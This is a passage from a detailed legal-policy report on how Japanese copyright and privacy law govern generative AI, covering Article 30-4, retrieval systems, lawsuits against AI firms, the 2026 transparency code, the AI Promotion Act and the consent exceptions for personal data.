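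Ueno considers the subcommittee's reading understandable because of Article 47-5, the narrower exception for services that show small extracts with their results. Article 47-5 also allows copying to prepare for those services, under stricter conditions than Article 30-4. Those conditions would have little effect if Article 30-4 already covered every copy made for analysis, including copies made in order to output protected expression.

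Under Echi's reading, rights holders could still rely on the proviso, which Echi interprets more broadly than Ueno does. The two disagree partly about whether the article's main condition or its proviso should deal with harmful training. This matters in practice because the main condition depends on the developer's purpose, while the proviso depends on harm to the copyright owner.

### Retrieval systems that return protected text

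Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a program searches a collection of documents and passes the most relevant ones to the model, which writes an answer based on them. The company running the chatbot may not have trained the model on those documents, but it has copied them to search them, and the answer may repeat their wording.

AXIES, an association of Japanese universities concerned with information technology, gives retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as an example of mixed purposes in its summary of the official guidance. If a company copies works as input so that the system will generate something similar to them, Article 30-4 does not apply, and the company must rely on Article 47-5 or get permission.

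The subcommittee accepted that Article 47-5 can cover RAG, but only if the service's use of the works is minor and incidental to providing the result. The agency's earlier guidance gives the example of a medical service that analyses past case reports, suggests the best treatment for a patient and shows short extracts as evidence. The extracts are incidental because the doctor uses the service to get the recommendation.

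A news chatbot that reproduces most of an article is harder to defend, because the reader gets the article itself. If the chatbot reports only the facts in its own words, its answer contains nothing that copyright protects, even if the reader no longer has a reason to visit the newspaper's website. Commercial broadcasters told the government panel in April 2026 that such "zero-click" searches threatened their advertising income. Copyright law can help them only if the service copies their expression, either in the answer or while preparing it.

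### Imitating a style

The subcommittee's members agreed that a generated picture does not infringe if it shares only ideas or style with existing works, but they disagreed about whether training a model only on one illustrator's work would "unreasonably prejudice" the illustrator's interests under the proviso. Customers could use such a model to make thousands of pictures in the illustrator's style without copying any particular drawing, and the illustrator might lose commissions.

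Most members thought it would not, because the illustrator has no copyright in a style and so loses nothing that copyright protects. A minority replied that the "interests" in the proviso need not be the same as the losses caused by infringement, and that replacing demand for a particular creator's work could be enough. Echi and another scholar, Toshiya Kaneko, take a similar view and think the majority allows too much.

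The subcommittee recorded the minority opinion in the main text, attributing it to "a certain number" of members. According to Ueno, it put all other minority opinions in footnotes. Ueno sides with the majority and compares the problem to reverse engineering. Everyone accepts that a company may study a rival's program under Article 30-4 and write its own using the same unprotected methods, even though the rival may lose sales. He also fears that the minority view would discourage specialised models.

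The comparison is partly convincing, but a rival's programmers still have to write the new program, while a model can produce thousands of pictures in an afternoon. The minority was concerned about this difference in scale. The majority answered that copyright has never protected artists from competition in their own style, however much there is.

The line between style and expression is also hard to apply when someone trains a model. A person who fine-tunes a model on one illustrator's work may want only the style, such as soft colours and long shadows, but the model may learn the characters too. If the person intends the model to reproduce the illustrator's creative expression, the mixed-purpose rule applies and there is no need to argue over the proviso.

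### Databases on sale and websites that block crawlers

Everyone on the subcommittee agreed that the proviso protects a database organised and sold for data analysis. The subcommittee then considered a newspaper that lets the public read articles on its website and also sells access to a database of them through an API, which lets programs fetch data in an organised form. If a developer avoids the fee by copying articles from the website, and the resulting collection contains the database's creative expression, the proviso may apply.

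The subcommittee applied similar reasoning to databases not yet on sale. If a website's owner blocks crawlers, usually with a robots.txt file, and has sold databases or licences before, one may infer that it plans to sell its current material for analysis. A developer who bypasses the block and collects articles in bulk may then harm a future market for the database.

This gives rights holders less than it seems to, because the proviso protects the database and gives its owner no claim over the individual articles. Under the Copyright Act, a database is a work only if the selection or systematic arrangement of its contents is creative. According to Ueno, the developer's own collection would have to share that creativity, for example in the choice of which events to report. He adds that an ordinary article archive does not qualify merely because its owner licenses it for analysis.

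An illustrator who blocks crawlers but sells no database therefore gets little help from this part of the guidance. In a July 2024 checklist, the agency told rights holders that they could legally prevent training on their works by arranging for the sale of a database containing them. Ueno criticises this advice, arguing that the database's owner might have a claim but the illustrator still could not stop someone from copying the drawings one by one for analysis.

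Ueno would generally limit the proviso to databases made for analysis, at least for copying that was legal before 2019. He argues that the Diet meant to widen the freedom to analyse works and that an upper house committee said permitted uses should remain permitted. Echi disagrees with this limit. The subcommittee did not settle the argument, so a newspaper without a database made for analysis cannot be sure whether the proviso protects it.

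Copying from a pirate site for training is not automatically illegal, but the subcommittee urged developers not to collect data from sites they know contain pirated works. It warned that collecting such data could count against them if their models later produced infringing output.

### Who is liable for what a model produces

A picture or text made with AI infringes copyright under the same two conditions as one made by hand. It must be similar to the protected expression of an existing work, and it must depend on that work, so someone who independently writes the same tune as another composer does not infringe.

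Dependence is difficult to judge when the user has never seen the work but the model was trained on it. The subcommittee concluded that dependence is generally presumed in that case, so a user can infringe unknowingly. According to AXIES, an owner who doesn't know what is in the training data can still establish dependence by showing that the user had access to the work, or that the output is so similar that coincidence is unlikely.

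According to the subcommittee, a user may be able to show that there was no dependence if the system has technical safeguards that ensure it cannot output the expression it learned. Koji Okumura, the Keio University law professor, would instead find dependence if the model retains a work's expression, but not if it retains only ideas. Both approaches require evidence about a model's internals that an ordinary user does not have.

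The person who generates or publishes the output is normally responsible. But the subcommittee thought the company supplying the AI was more likely to be liable if its system often produced infringing copies, or if it knew this was likely and did nothing to prevent it. Effective safeguards reduce the risk of liability. Publishers told the government panel in April 2026 that developers should share liability whenever their systems produce infringing work.

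Umebayashi (2026) reports in *肖像画をChatGPTに読み込ませて出力→加工して納品 委託先による著作権侵害で、小学館「サライ.jp」が謝罪* that a website of the publisher Shogakukan apologised in September 2026 for an infringing illustration. A freelance illustrator had uploaded a portrait on display at Okayama Castle to ChatGPT without permission, retouched the result and delivered it as commissioned work. Because the illustrator supplied the portrait, the infringement did not depend on whether OpenAI had trained on it.

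### Court cases over retrieval and output

The largest Japanese lawsuits concern AI search. In August 2025 the *Yomiuri Shimbun* sued the American company Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court for about 2.17 billion yen. It alleged that Perplexity had copied nearly 120,000 of its articles between February and June that year to answer users' questions. Later that month the *Nikkei* and the *Asahi Shimbun* sued jointly, each seeking 2.2 billion yen. They accused Perplexity of ignoring their robots.txt instructions and attributing false information to the newspapers.

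These suits are about fetching articles and using them in answers, so the court could decide them without ruling on training. Article 47-5 is likely to matter more than the rule on training models with news. If Perplexity relies on Article 47-5, the judges may have to decide how much of an article a service can show before the use stops being minor. They may also have to consider whether Article 30-4 covers copies that a company makes for retrieval.

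After OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, users posted many clips resembling Japanese anime and game characters on social media. OpenAI initially expected rights holders to request exclusion if they didn't want their characters used. In October the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), an anti-piracy body whose members include major anime and game companies, asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission. CODA argued that Japanese law generally requires prior permission, and that letting owners object later does not protect a company from liability.

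CODA had a strong case about the videos, since making and publishing a recognisable copy of a character requires permission. Its argument that copying during training may infringe when the model reproduces particular works is less certain. Under the General Understanding, resemblances to existing works are only a possible sign of the developer's purpose, and they count only if they are remarkably frequent. If OpenAI had done the copying abroad, a court would also have to decide whether Japanese law applied.

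In November 2025, police in Chiba Prefecture referred a man to prosecutors on suspicion of using someone else's AI-generated picture on a book cover without permission. 論点マップ's *生成AIによる著作物の無断学習を法律で規制すべきか* (2026), a machine-compiled guide to the debate, describes this as the first such referral in Japan. The referral does not establish that the man was guilty or that the picture was protected by copyright.

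Whether the picture is a copyright work depends on what its maker contributed. According to press reports, the maker entered more than 20,000 instructions. In AXIES's summary, a large number of attempts does not by itself make a picture a copyright work, but repeatedly checking the results and correcting the instructions may count as a creative contribution. Kansai TV's *「人類皆殺しにしかねない」元開発者が警鐘のAI “AI著作物”で前例なき裁判 文学賞も席巻 突きつけられた深刻な問い* reported in September 2026 on a civil suit that raises the same problem. Sai, an Osaka company that sells AI-made pictures of hair models, is demanding 26 million yen in damages from a salon in Chiba Prefecture, which it accuses of reworking its pictures with AI. The salon replies that the likeness is a coincidence and that AI-generated images have no copyright.

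Copyright does not protect a person's voice, so performers have relied on publicity rights, which protect the commercial value of a well-known person's identity. News On Japan's *Tokyo Court Recognizes Voice Rights in Landmark AI Ruling* (2026) covers a suit by the voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda against TikTok's operator. The court held that unauthorised use of AI voices resembling those of celebrities can infringe these rights.

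No Japanese court is known to have ruled on whether Article 30-4 covers the training of a generative model, and none of these cases is limited to that question. Publishers told the government panel in April 2026 that the absence of lawsuits did not mean there was no problem, because suing was too much of a burden for individual rights holders and many had given up. The newspaper suits are consistent with that explanation, since the plaintiffs are three of the country's largest news companies.

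### The code on training data

A rights holder who wants to sue needs to know whether a developer used the work. In August 2026 the government adopted the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, which asks companies to disclose more about their training data. The code draws on the aims of the AI Promotion Act but has no legal force.

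The code applies to companies that develop generative AI for the public or build it into public services, including foreign companies whose services are available in Japan. Under its "comply or explain" method, a company that accepts the code must either follow each principle or publish its reasons for not doing so, and should normally review its disclosures every year. No principle requires a company to reveal trade secrets or sensitive security information. The Cabinet Office lists the companies that file but does not check what they write.

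Filing opened on 26 October 2026. Akinai (2026) found five companies on the first day's list and compared several of their statements in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*.

| Principle | What a company should disclose | Who can ask | First-day responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An overview of its models, training data, crawlers and measures to protect intellectual property | Nobody needs to ask; the company publishes it | Google published an overview, including a list of its crawlers |
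| 2 | Whether its training data included material at a given web address | Rights holders who are taking or preparing legal action, and their lawyers | Google and ABEJA declined; SB Intuitions agreed within reasonable limits |
| 3 | Whether its training data included a work resembling something a user generated | The user who noticed the resemblance | Google and ABEJA declined; SB Intuitions agreed within reasonable limits |

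Google said it declined because a model does not store its training data or the addresses the data came from, because the company has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether it used a particular address, and because answering could expose trade secrets or security information. The first reason is weak, since Principle 2 covers the data the developer used, not what remains in the model. The second is better, but under the code, a company without a suitable system should explain when it will have one, and Akinai found no date in Google's statement.

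ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, said it did not have the web addresses its training data came from. Its representative had made a similar point to the government panel in April on behalf of 11 start-ups. A developer usually starts its crawler at a newspaper's front page, and the crawler follows the links from there, so the developer never makes a list of articles. The representative said that ordinary crawlers do not automatically record every address. But SB Intuitions, which develops Japanese language models, agreed to answer requests as far as its records reasonably allow, which suggests that at least some developers can give partial answers.

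The arguments over the draft had followed similar lines. The government received 2,161 comments, 99 of them from companies and other organisations. The main objections and requests at the April hearing were these:

- Record companies feared that developers would use trade secrecy to avoid meaningful disclosure. Their international federation wanted to delete a limit restricting answers to information that a company can easily access and verify. The limit is still in the final code.
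- JEITA, the electronics industry association, wanted lighter treatment for low-risk services, such as business software trained on a customer's own data. It also worried that the conscientious companies would bear most of the cost.
- The start-ups questioned why copyright owners should get more help with evidence than people suing over harm to life or health. They added that small firms often have no trained lawyer to judge whether a request comes from the real owner.

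Companies got some of what they wanted. In its opinion on the revised draft, *「生成 AI の適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（修文案）」に関する意見* (2026), the software industry group BSA welcomed the narrower scope and the explicit statement that the code was not binding. The government also removed a reference to the EU's AI Act. The Cabinet Office's December 2025 draft, *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, had named the Act as one of its models, and start-ups had complained that the Act contained nothing like Principles 2 and 3.

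*Shimbun Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper, made the opposite criticism, calling the code toothless because it carried no penalties. The broadcasters supported the code but wanted the government to keep looking for ways to make it effective. They also asked AI companies not to train on websites whose owners object. Principle 1 asks companies to disclose whether they obey robots.txt and respect paywalls. This encourages them to honor opt-outs voluntarily, but it does not create a legal right to opt out, which Article 30-4 also lacks. Google already lets website owners refuse some AI uses of their pages.

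A full answer under Principle 2 would help owners more in a dispute over output, where proof that a developer used a work generally establishes dependence. It would not prove that the training was illegal, because Article 30-4 permits most training. JEITA argued that owners do not need help proving dependence, since a court can already infer it from a close resemblance. That is true, but the disclosure could matter when the resemblance is weaker or when an owner wants to challenge the training itself.

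### Proposals for payment and for amending Article 30-4

In April 2026, book and magazine publishers asked AI companies to train on works only under licence. They accepted that AI has to learn from existing works, as people do, but argued that a model learns without human limits and can produce enough material to displace the works it learned from. If nobody pays for those works, they said, people will stop creating new ones. Their associations were also preparing advice on AI clauses in authors' contracts and on supplying books to AI companies.

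A licence requirement would reverse the basic rule of Article 30-4 unless companies adopted it voluntarily. Record companies proposed a smaller step, that the government consider making disclosure a legal duty if the code proved ineffective. A disclosure duty would make unlicensed use easier to find, though it would not entitle anyone to payment.

Political parties have also disagreed over whether to amend the article. According to 論点マップ, which draws on party policies and questionnaire answers from 2024, the Communist Party said an amendment was necessary and wanted to protect artists from unauthorised training. The Democratic Party for the People preferred to study actual cases before considering an amendment. Komeito, then in the ruling coalition, focused on clarifying the existing article. These positions predate the government's code and may have changed.

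Recent copyright legislation has dealt with matters other than generative AI. On 17 June 2026 the Diet passed an amendment to the Copyright Act that will let record producers and performers collect fees when shops and other businesses play background music, *Shimbun Akahata* reported. The government's intellectual property plan for 2026 provided for work on the transparency code, stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights (Sekiguchi, 2026, *Japan's 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy*). Collective enforcement could help creators who cannot afford to sue alone, but only if they have a claim under existing law.

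The Agency for Cultural Affairs' copyright policy subcommittee met in August and November 2026. The published agendas, including *第26期 文化審議会 著作権分科会 政策小委員会（第2回）を開催します* for the November meeting, list hearings on piracy and do not mention amending Article 30-4. Ryo Shimanami, a Kobe University law professor who takes part in the agency's discussions on AI, told Kansai TV that something must be wrong with a legal system that leaves creators unable to earn a living. He also warned that excessive rights could prevent people from using a valuable technology.

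Meanwhile, publishers have tried to limit the supply of books to AI developers. *Japans Verleger fordern Buchgroßhändler zum Stopp der Verkäufe an Anthropic auf* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that a subsidiary of the wholesaler Nippan sold Japanese books to the American AI company Anthropic between December 2024 and December 2025. A US court case revealed the sales, and in October 2026 Japanese publishers asked the wholesaler to stop. Publishers can make this request without proving that training infringes copyright, but they cannot stop a developer from buying the same books in an ordinary shop.

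## 2025: the AI Promotion Act

On 28 May 2025, while creators and AI companies were arguing over Article 30-4, the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act. The Act commits the government to promoting AI, creates a headquarters under the prime minister to plan the work, and directs companies to cooperate. It does not give anyone permission to copy a work or use personal data.

### Why guidelines were no longer enough

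Until 2025 Japan dealt with AI through its existing laws and a growing set of non-binding guidelines. In June 2023 the PPC reminded businesses and public bodies that the APPI applied when they used generative AI. In April 2024 two ministries published general guidelines for companies that develop, supply or use AI. Earlier that year the government had signalled a preference for strong regulation, according to Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan’s AI Promotion Act*. In July it set up a study group to consider whether AI needed its own law.

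The group heard from 15 researchers, companies and other bodies, including Google, Meta, ABEJA and the city of Kobe. Its draft report drew 4,557 comments, according to the secretariat's summary of the consultation. The newspaper association and JASRAC were among the 38 organisations that replied. The group and its parent council published the final version, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), on 4 February 2025, and the Cabinet approved a bill later that month.

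The government gave two reasons for the bill: Japan was behind in AI, and its people were worried about it. The Cabinet Office's summary of the bill cites Stanford University's figures for private investment in AI in 2023, which put Japan 12th in the world with about $0.7 billion. The United States had $67.2 billion, China $7.8 billion and Britain $3.8 billion. The summary also relies on surveys by Japan's communications ministry and the accounting firm KPMG:

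| | Japan | United States | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals using generative AI | 9% | 46% | 56% | 35% |
| Companies using it at work | 47% | 85% | 84% | 73% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 74% | 39% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 56% | 65% |

The Diet had these figures at the time. A year later, individual use in Japan had reached 27%, according to the Cabinet Office (2025).

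In January 2025, officials wrote an article-by-article explanation of the draft bill for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau. They argued that people avoided AI because they feared its risks, so Japan had to reduce that fear to get more people to use AI. They cited a 2024 poll in which about 80% of people who had used AI felt more hope than worry about its spread, while about 70% of those who had never used it felt more worry.

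The poll does not show that worry stops people from using AI, since using it may also make people less worried. The international figures are also inconclusive, since Americans were less likely than Germans to think current rules made AI safe, but more of them used it.

The same explanation lists fear of infringing copyright as one of the main obstacles to using AI, along with poor understanding of what AI is good for. Officials were thinking of users who might infringe, whereas creators complained that the law let developers take too much of their work. The bill addressed users' fears through guidance and education and did not change copyright law.

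Guidelines could have done some of this, but officials also wanted a central body with clear authority to ask other ministries for cooperation. The existing law on national science policy covered only research, the one on digital technology policy covered only use, and neither mentioned national security. The study group added that the government could not investigate harmful uses of AI without help from companies, many of them foreign. It thought a statutory duty would have some influence on them even without a penalty.

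The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* gives the aim as making Japan "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". At the February meeting that discussed the final report, the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, described this as minimising risks and maximising benefits, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes.

### The votes and the objections

The lower house approved the bill in April 2025 and the upper house passed it into law on 28 May. The governing Liberal Democratic Party and Komeito voted for it in the upper house, as did three opposition parties, the Constitutional Democrats, the Japan Innovation Party and the Democratic Party for the People, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025).

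The Communist Party and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, voted against the bill. The Communists objected that it did not ban military uses of AI. Satoshi Inoue, a Communist, told the upper house's committee that without a ban the bill would lead to weapons that find and kill people. Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Inoue calls for ban on military use of AI* (2025) reports his remarks and presents the party's side. The Act describes AI as important for national security and does not ban its military use.

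Supporters of the bill also worried that it was too weak. The lower house committee passed a supplementary resolution with 15 items. In one, it asked the government to avoid burdening companies with heavy demands for information when investigating or advising them, but also to consider effective measures against companies that ignore its advice where the risk is serious. In another, it asked the government to consider binding rules, stricter for greater risks, if new dangers appear that existing law cannot handle.

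The upper house committee's resolution, adopted on 27 May, has 20 items. It repeats these requests and extends the concern about companies that do not respond to include foreign ones. Both committees asked the government to consider new legislation, if necessary, on infringement of intellectual property through AI, but only the upper house committee added that the government should take particular care to protect rights holders. Both also wanted more Japanese-language data for domestic AI models, and left the government to decide how to reconcile this with protecting the people who create the data.

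### What the Act sets up

The Act's principles and most of the duties it creates took effect on 4 June 2025. The chapters on the Basic Plan and the headquarters followed on 1 September, when the Act came fully into force, according to the OECD.

Under the principles in Article 3, Japan should keep the ability to research and develop AI itself, and its AI industry should become more competitive. The government should plan for all stages together, from basic research to everyday use, because they are closely linked. To prevent harm, it must take measures such as ensuring transparency. Japan should also try to lead international cooperation.

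The AI Strategy Headquarters drafts a national AI plan, the Basic Plan, for the Cabinet to approve, and coordinates the ministries' work. The prime minister leads the headquarters, every other minister is a member, and a panel of outside experts advises it. It can ask ministries, local governments and public corporations for documents and explanations. It can also ask companies for help, but only when it considers this particularly necessary. The headquarters first met on 12 September 2025.

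Most of the Act's duties fall on the state, which must support research, train specialists, promote education about AI, issue guidelines and take part in making international rules. Universities, other research institutes and citizens are to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures. Article 7 sets a stricter duty for businesses, which "must cooperate", according to Japanese Law Translation's English text. The article covers companies that develop or supply AI products and any others that intend to use AI in their business, so it applies to Google and also to a hotel that answers bookings with a chatbot.

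*Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, by the privacy think tank FPF, describes businesses' duty as one of making an effort to cooperate. That analysis relied on a machine translation, and the Japanese text supports the stronger reading that businesses must cooperate. The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because the Act does not define cooperation or set a penalty for refusing it.

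Under Article 16, the government collects information about AI, analyses cases in which improper development or use has violated people's rights, and considers what to do about them. It then gives companies and others guidance, advice or information, or takes "other necessary measures".

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on leaked customer records, and it gives out people's home addresses. Under Article 16, the government could ask the developer how this happened, advise it to fix the problem and warn the public. It could not use the Act to fine the developer or order it to delete the model. The PPC might be able to act under the APPI, using powers it already had before 2025.

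The Japan News reported that the government can also publish the names of companies that misuse AI. The Act does not mention publishing names, so any such power has to come from its general wording on providing information and taking other measures. It is therefore unclear when the government would name a company and what chance the company would have to reply first.

### What the Act does about data

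The Act treats data both as something AI developers need and as something they may misuse. Article 12 addresses the need by directing the national government to "promote the expansion and shared use of facilities and equipment" for large-scale computing, and of data sets, so that research institutes and businesses can use them widely. It defines a data set as a "collection of the information collected for specific purposes".

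Officials were thinking mainly of public data. In their explanation of the draft, they wrote that the state and its research institutes hold large amounts of good data in many fields, and that providing it would help new companies enter the market. For example, training on the state's Japanese-language data could make a model's Japanese more natural. They also mentioned medical and chemical data for drug discovery, and suggested publishing data sets online.

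Article 12 places a duty on the government alone. It does not require a newspaper or a hospital to contribute anything, or let anyone use their material without permission. Suppose a national research institute wants to assemble a data set of Japanese medical texts and share it with the Osaka company that is building a health chatbot. Article 12 gives the government a good reason to pay for the staff and computers. But if the institute wants to include newspaper articles, it must still rely on Article 30-4 or get the publishers' permission to copy and share them.

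A private hospital still needs patients' consent or an exception in the APPI to disclose their records. One existing exception covers disclosures based on another law, but Article 12 is unlikely to satisfy it because the article neither orders nor authorises a hospital to disclose anything.

Article 3 lists leaks of personal information and copyright infringement among the harms that improper development or use of AI may encourage. The officials' explanation gives an example of each. In the first, an employee types customers' details into an AI service without finding out who will receive them, which is the kind of carelessness that the government wanted guidelines to prevent. In the second, a developer trains a model on a website that it knows carries pirated works, and also fails to stop the model from producing close imitations.

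The second example does not restrict Article 30-4, which does not require a developer to use lawful copies, because it comes from an internal explanation of a principle for government policy. The Act does not make training on pirated works illegal. It also does not require developers to disclose their data, although the study group knew that the EU and California had passed laws requiring this. The group recommended only that official guidelines consider "appropriate transparency" for training data, and warned against disclosure that would burden companies or expose their secrets.

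The Act deliberately left the rules on copyright and personal information as they were, because the study group had concluded that existing law should remain the basis for dealing with both. The only existing law it amends is the one that establishes the Cabinet Office, to give the office new responsibilities.

The Act is best read as a statement of national policy. More than six years earlier, Article 30-4 had given developers broad freedom to copy works, and the 2026 privacy amendment would turn the policy of making more data available into a legal exception. But the work on privacy began before the Act. The PPC was already reviewing the APPI and had published its proposal to relax consent requirements for AI development in March 2025, two months before the Act passed.

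### The first Basic Plan

The Cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. Its four themes are using AI more, strengthening Japan's ability to develop it, leading on AI governance, and adapting society to it. A draft of the plan aimed to raise public use of AI to 50% and eventually 80%, according to TRT World's *Japan unveils plan to boost AI use to 80 percent of population* (2025).

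The plan calls for platforms through which organisations can share high-quality data in fields such as medicine, education and construction. According to an April 2026 client note by the law firm White & Case, it also says the government will consider amending the APPI and other laws. Both depend on action outside the plan. For example, a ministry can fund a medical data platform, but only the Diet can change the rules on what data hospitals may add to it without asking patients.

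The expert panel's discussion of the draft on 5 December shows this division of work, as neither the PPC nor the education ministry treated the plan as a new legal basis for using data. According to the minutes, a PPC secretariat official said the commission was designing a consent exception meant to allow broad use of the data needed to develop AI models. The education ministry, which oversees the Agency for Cultural Affairs, answered concerns about copyright by promising to publicise the 2024 General Understanding and bring creators and companies together.

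The plan has a more direct effect through spending. White & Case counted 502.7 billion yen for AI in the government's draft budget for the 2026 financial year. About 90% was for strengthening development, including 387.3 billion yen for models that can handle several kinds of data and run robots. AI governance was to receive 1.1 billion yen, or about 0.2%. The Act's promise to promote AI thus came with far more funding than its promise to control the risks, but the shares are a poor measure of how much each goal matters to the government, because good safety rules cost less than computers.

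The government intends to revise the plan every year for now. A draft of the second plan, from mid-2026, adds work on making public data machine-readable and on tools for cleaning and sharing company data. In the draft, the government also promises to prepare detailed rules for the privacy amendment if the Diet passes it, which again leaves the legal permission to another law.

### Investigations and the question of strength

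In the draft of the second plan, the government promises to use its research and investigation power under Article 16 more nimbly. This suggests officials had begun to use the power and wanted to respond faster. The draft lists deepfakes, unauthorised use of people's voices and possible copyright infringement as problems that had attracted public attention in the previous six months. It does not name any company the government had investigated or advised, or report what any investigation found, so it is hard to judge whether the power had changed anyone's behaviour.

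The study group favored a light law partly because existing laws already covered many harms. Prosecutors did not need an AI law to prosecute people who put celebrities' faces on performers in sexual videos, wrote a computer virus with generative AI, or used an invented woman to defraud someone. The group also thought that strict rules would take too long to write and soon be out of date.

Its main concern, however, was that Japanese companies take legal compliance so seriously that they might hold back new research and services more than a new regulation required. In 2017, the advisory council on copyright had responded differently to the same caution, by proposing permissions written into the law. The AI Promotion Act avoids strict prohibitions but also offers no new permissions, so it does little to help a company that is unsure whether it may use a particular data set.

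The same caution may make a law without penalties work better on domestic companies than on foreign ones. FPF suggests that publicly naming a company could be a strong deterrent in Japan because businesses there highly value their reputation. But the study group noted that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, and they may care less about criticism from the Japanese government. If so, the Act puts the most pressure on companies that were already likely to cooperate.

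Members of the expert panel raised related doubts about the official guidelines, which the headquarters adopted on 19 December 2025 under Article 13. Under the guidelines, the state, businesses and the public should match their precautions to the level of risk. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, said the government needed to monitor whether companies followed the guidelines and clarify how these related to Article 16. Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI Safety Institute, warned that the guidelines would amount to empty talk without concrete measures. She still thought stronger guidelines should come first, with work on legal reform alongside.

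Yosuke Okada, ABEJA's chief executive, was more worried about regulation that would hold back only Japanese companies, and wanted copyright problems handled internationally. His company develops AI and would benefit from lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable if the government cannot enforce its rules abroad. The concern is also a reason to give the government powers that work against foreign companies, which the upper house committee had asked it to consider.

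The argument that the act's powers were too weak has grown stronger since 2025. The light approach assumed that companies would cooperate and that the government could add rules if they did not. In November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill that would strengthen the state's authority and introduce penalties, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

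## 2015 to January 2026: the search for ways to use personal data without consent

The AI Promotion Act did not change the APPI's consent rules. By then the Diet had already created three ways for organisations to use personal data without getting consent from everyone concerned: anonymised information, a separate system for medical records, and pseudonymised information. All three were too narrow for a company that wanted detailed data from several organisations, and none covered collecting web pages.

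### Three earlier routes

A 2015 amendment to the APPI created the first such option, anonymised information, which businesses may share without consent. The PPC's standards require a business to delete or replace names and ID numbers, remove codes that link the altered records to the originals, and remove unusual details, such as a very rare disease. The business must publish what kinds of information the data contains, and recipients must not try to identify anyone.

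Unusual cases may be among the most useful hospital records for the Osaka company's health chatbot, but anonymisation removes the details that make them unusual. If the company also obtains anonymised records from a pharmacy chain, it cannot match prescriptions to hospital patients. In 2025 a submission to the PPC warned that strict anonymisation before training could leave an AI model poorly trained and make statistics less accurate.

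Under the Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act, enacted in 2017, a hospital can give named medical records to a government-certified body after informing patients and letting them refuse. The body matches records from different hospitals, anonymises them and supplies the results to researchers and companies. A 2023 amendment also lets the body supply pseudonymised records, which can keep rare diseases and exact test results, but only to government-certified users.

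This gives the Osaka company a legal source of data, though not the hospital's original records. Watanabe notes that the law reserves the handling of medical data for certified operators, so the company depends on what those operators have collected, and hospitals do not have to take part. The law does not help developers who need data on shopping, travel or banking.

A 2020 amendment to the APPI, fully in force from April 2022, added a category called pseudonymised information. To create it, a business replaces names and other identifying details but may keep the original records, so it could still work out who each person is. The business may analyse the altered data for a new purpose without consent, but it may not use the data to identify or contact anyone, and generally may not give it to another organisation.

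A hospital group could therefore train a model on its own patients' pseudonymised records, but could not send them to the Osaka company to train a product. In April 2024 the Digital Agency, the government body for digital policy, reported complaints that the rules allowed only in-house analysis and stopped companies from combining their data. It suggested allowing firms that analyse only pseudonymised data to produce statistics and supply them to other companies.

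The new routes also made the APPI more complicated. In *個人情報保護法の3年ごと見直しに対する意見*, Keidanren and seven other business groups (2024) listed six overlapping categories of information, including anonymised and pseudonymised information. They said companies struggled to tell which category a piece of information belonged to and which rules applied.

### The warning to OpenAI

All three routes start with data that an organisation already holds. But a company that trains a language model on web pages may not be legally allowed to collect some of the information in the first place. The PPC raised this problem in a warning to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dated 1 June 2023 and published the next day.

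The PPC told OpenAI not to acquire sensitive personal information about users or anyone else without their consent, unless an exception applied. When collecting data for machine learning, the PPC wanted the company to:

- take the measures needed to keep sensitive information out of the data it collects;
- reduce any sensitive information that may have got in, as soon as possible after collection;
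- delete any that it still finds, or make the people unidentifiable, as soon as possible and before turning the data into a training set;
- stop collecting sensitive information from a particular website or third party if the person concerned or the PPC asks, unless it has a legitimate reason to refuse.

The PPC told OpenAI not to handle sensitive information in messages from ChatGPT users who had chosen not to let the company train on what they typed, unless it had a legitimate reason. OpenAI also had to explain in Japanese, to both users and non-users, what it uses personal information for.

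This was the PPC's first administrative guidance to a generative AI platform, according to Atsumi & Sakai's *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023), a law firm's newsletter. The guidance carried no fine and did not order OpenAI to stop anything, whereas Italy's regulator had temporarily halted ChatGPT that spring. The PPC said it was weighing privacy against public benefits such as innovation and productivity, and might take further action if it found new concerns. According to MLex's *Japanese privacy commission's caution about OpenAI indicates shift toward more scrutiny*, privacy experts disagreed about the warning's merits but thought the PPC probably wanted to show that Japan was paying attention before chairing a meeting of G7 privacy regulators.

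The four steps are sensible precautions, but they fit the law badly because the APPI's consent rule for sensitive information has no exception for acquiring it by accident and deleting it later. If a crawler copies a restaurant review that mentions a waiter's epilepsy, and the waiter neither consented nor published the information, the company may have broken the rule as soon as it saved the page. The second and third steps deal with such cases, but the PPC did not promise that a company following them would be safe.

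Better filters would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. In *個人情報保護法の制度的課題と令和7年改正に向けた考察*, Keio University professor Shimpo (2025) argues that it is extremely difficult to prove that a training set contains no sensitive information, and concludes that the law should assume such information is present. Any developer collecting Japanese web pages in bulk faced the same difficulty as OpenAI, and small developers had less money to spend on filters.

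### The review and the fight over surcharges

The 2020 amendment required the government to review the APPI every three years. The PPC began the next review in November 2023 and published an interim report on 27 June 2024. It planned to amend the law in 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *個人情報保護委員会：3年ごと見直しの中間整理を発表* (2024). The interim report covered the use of data without consent, but much of it concerned stronger protection, including rules on children's and biometric data, surcharges, and lawsuits by consumer groups.

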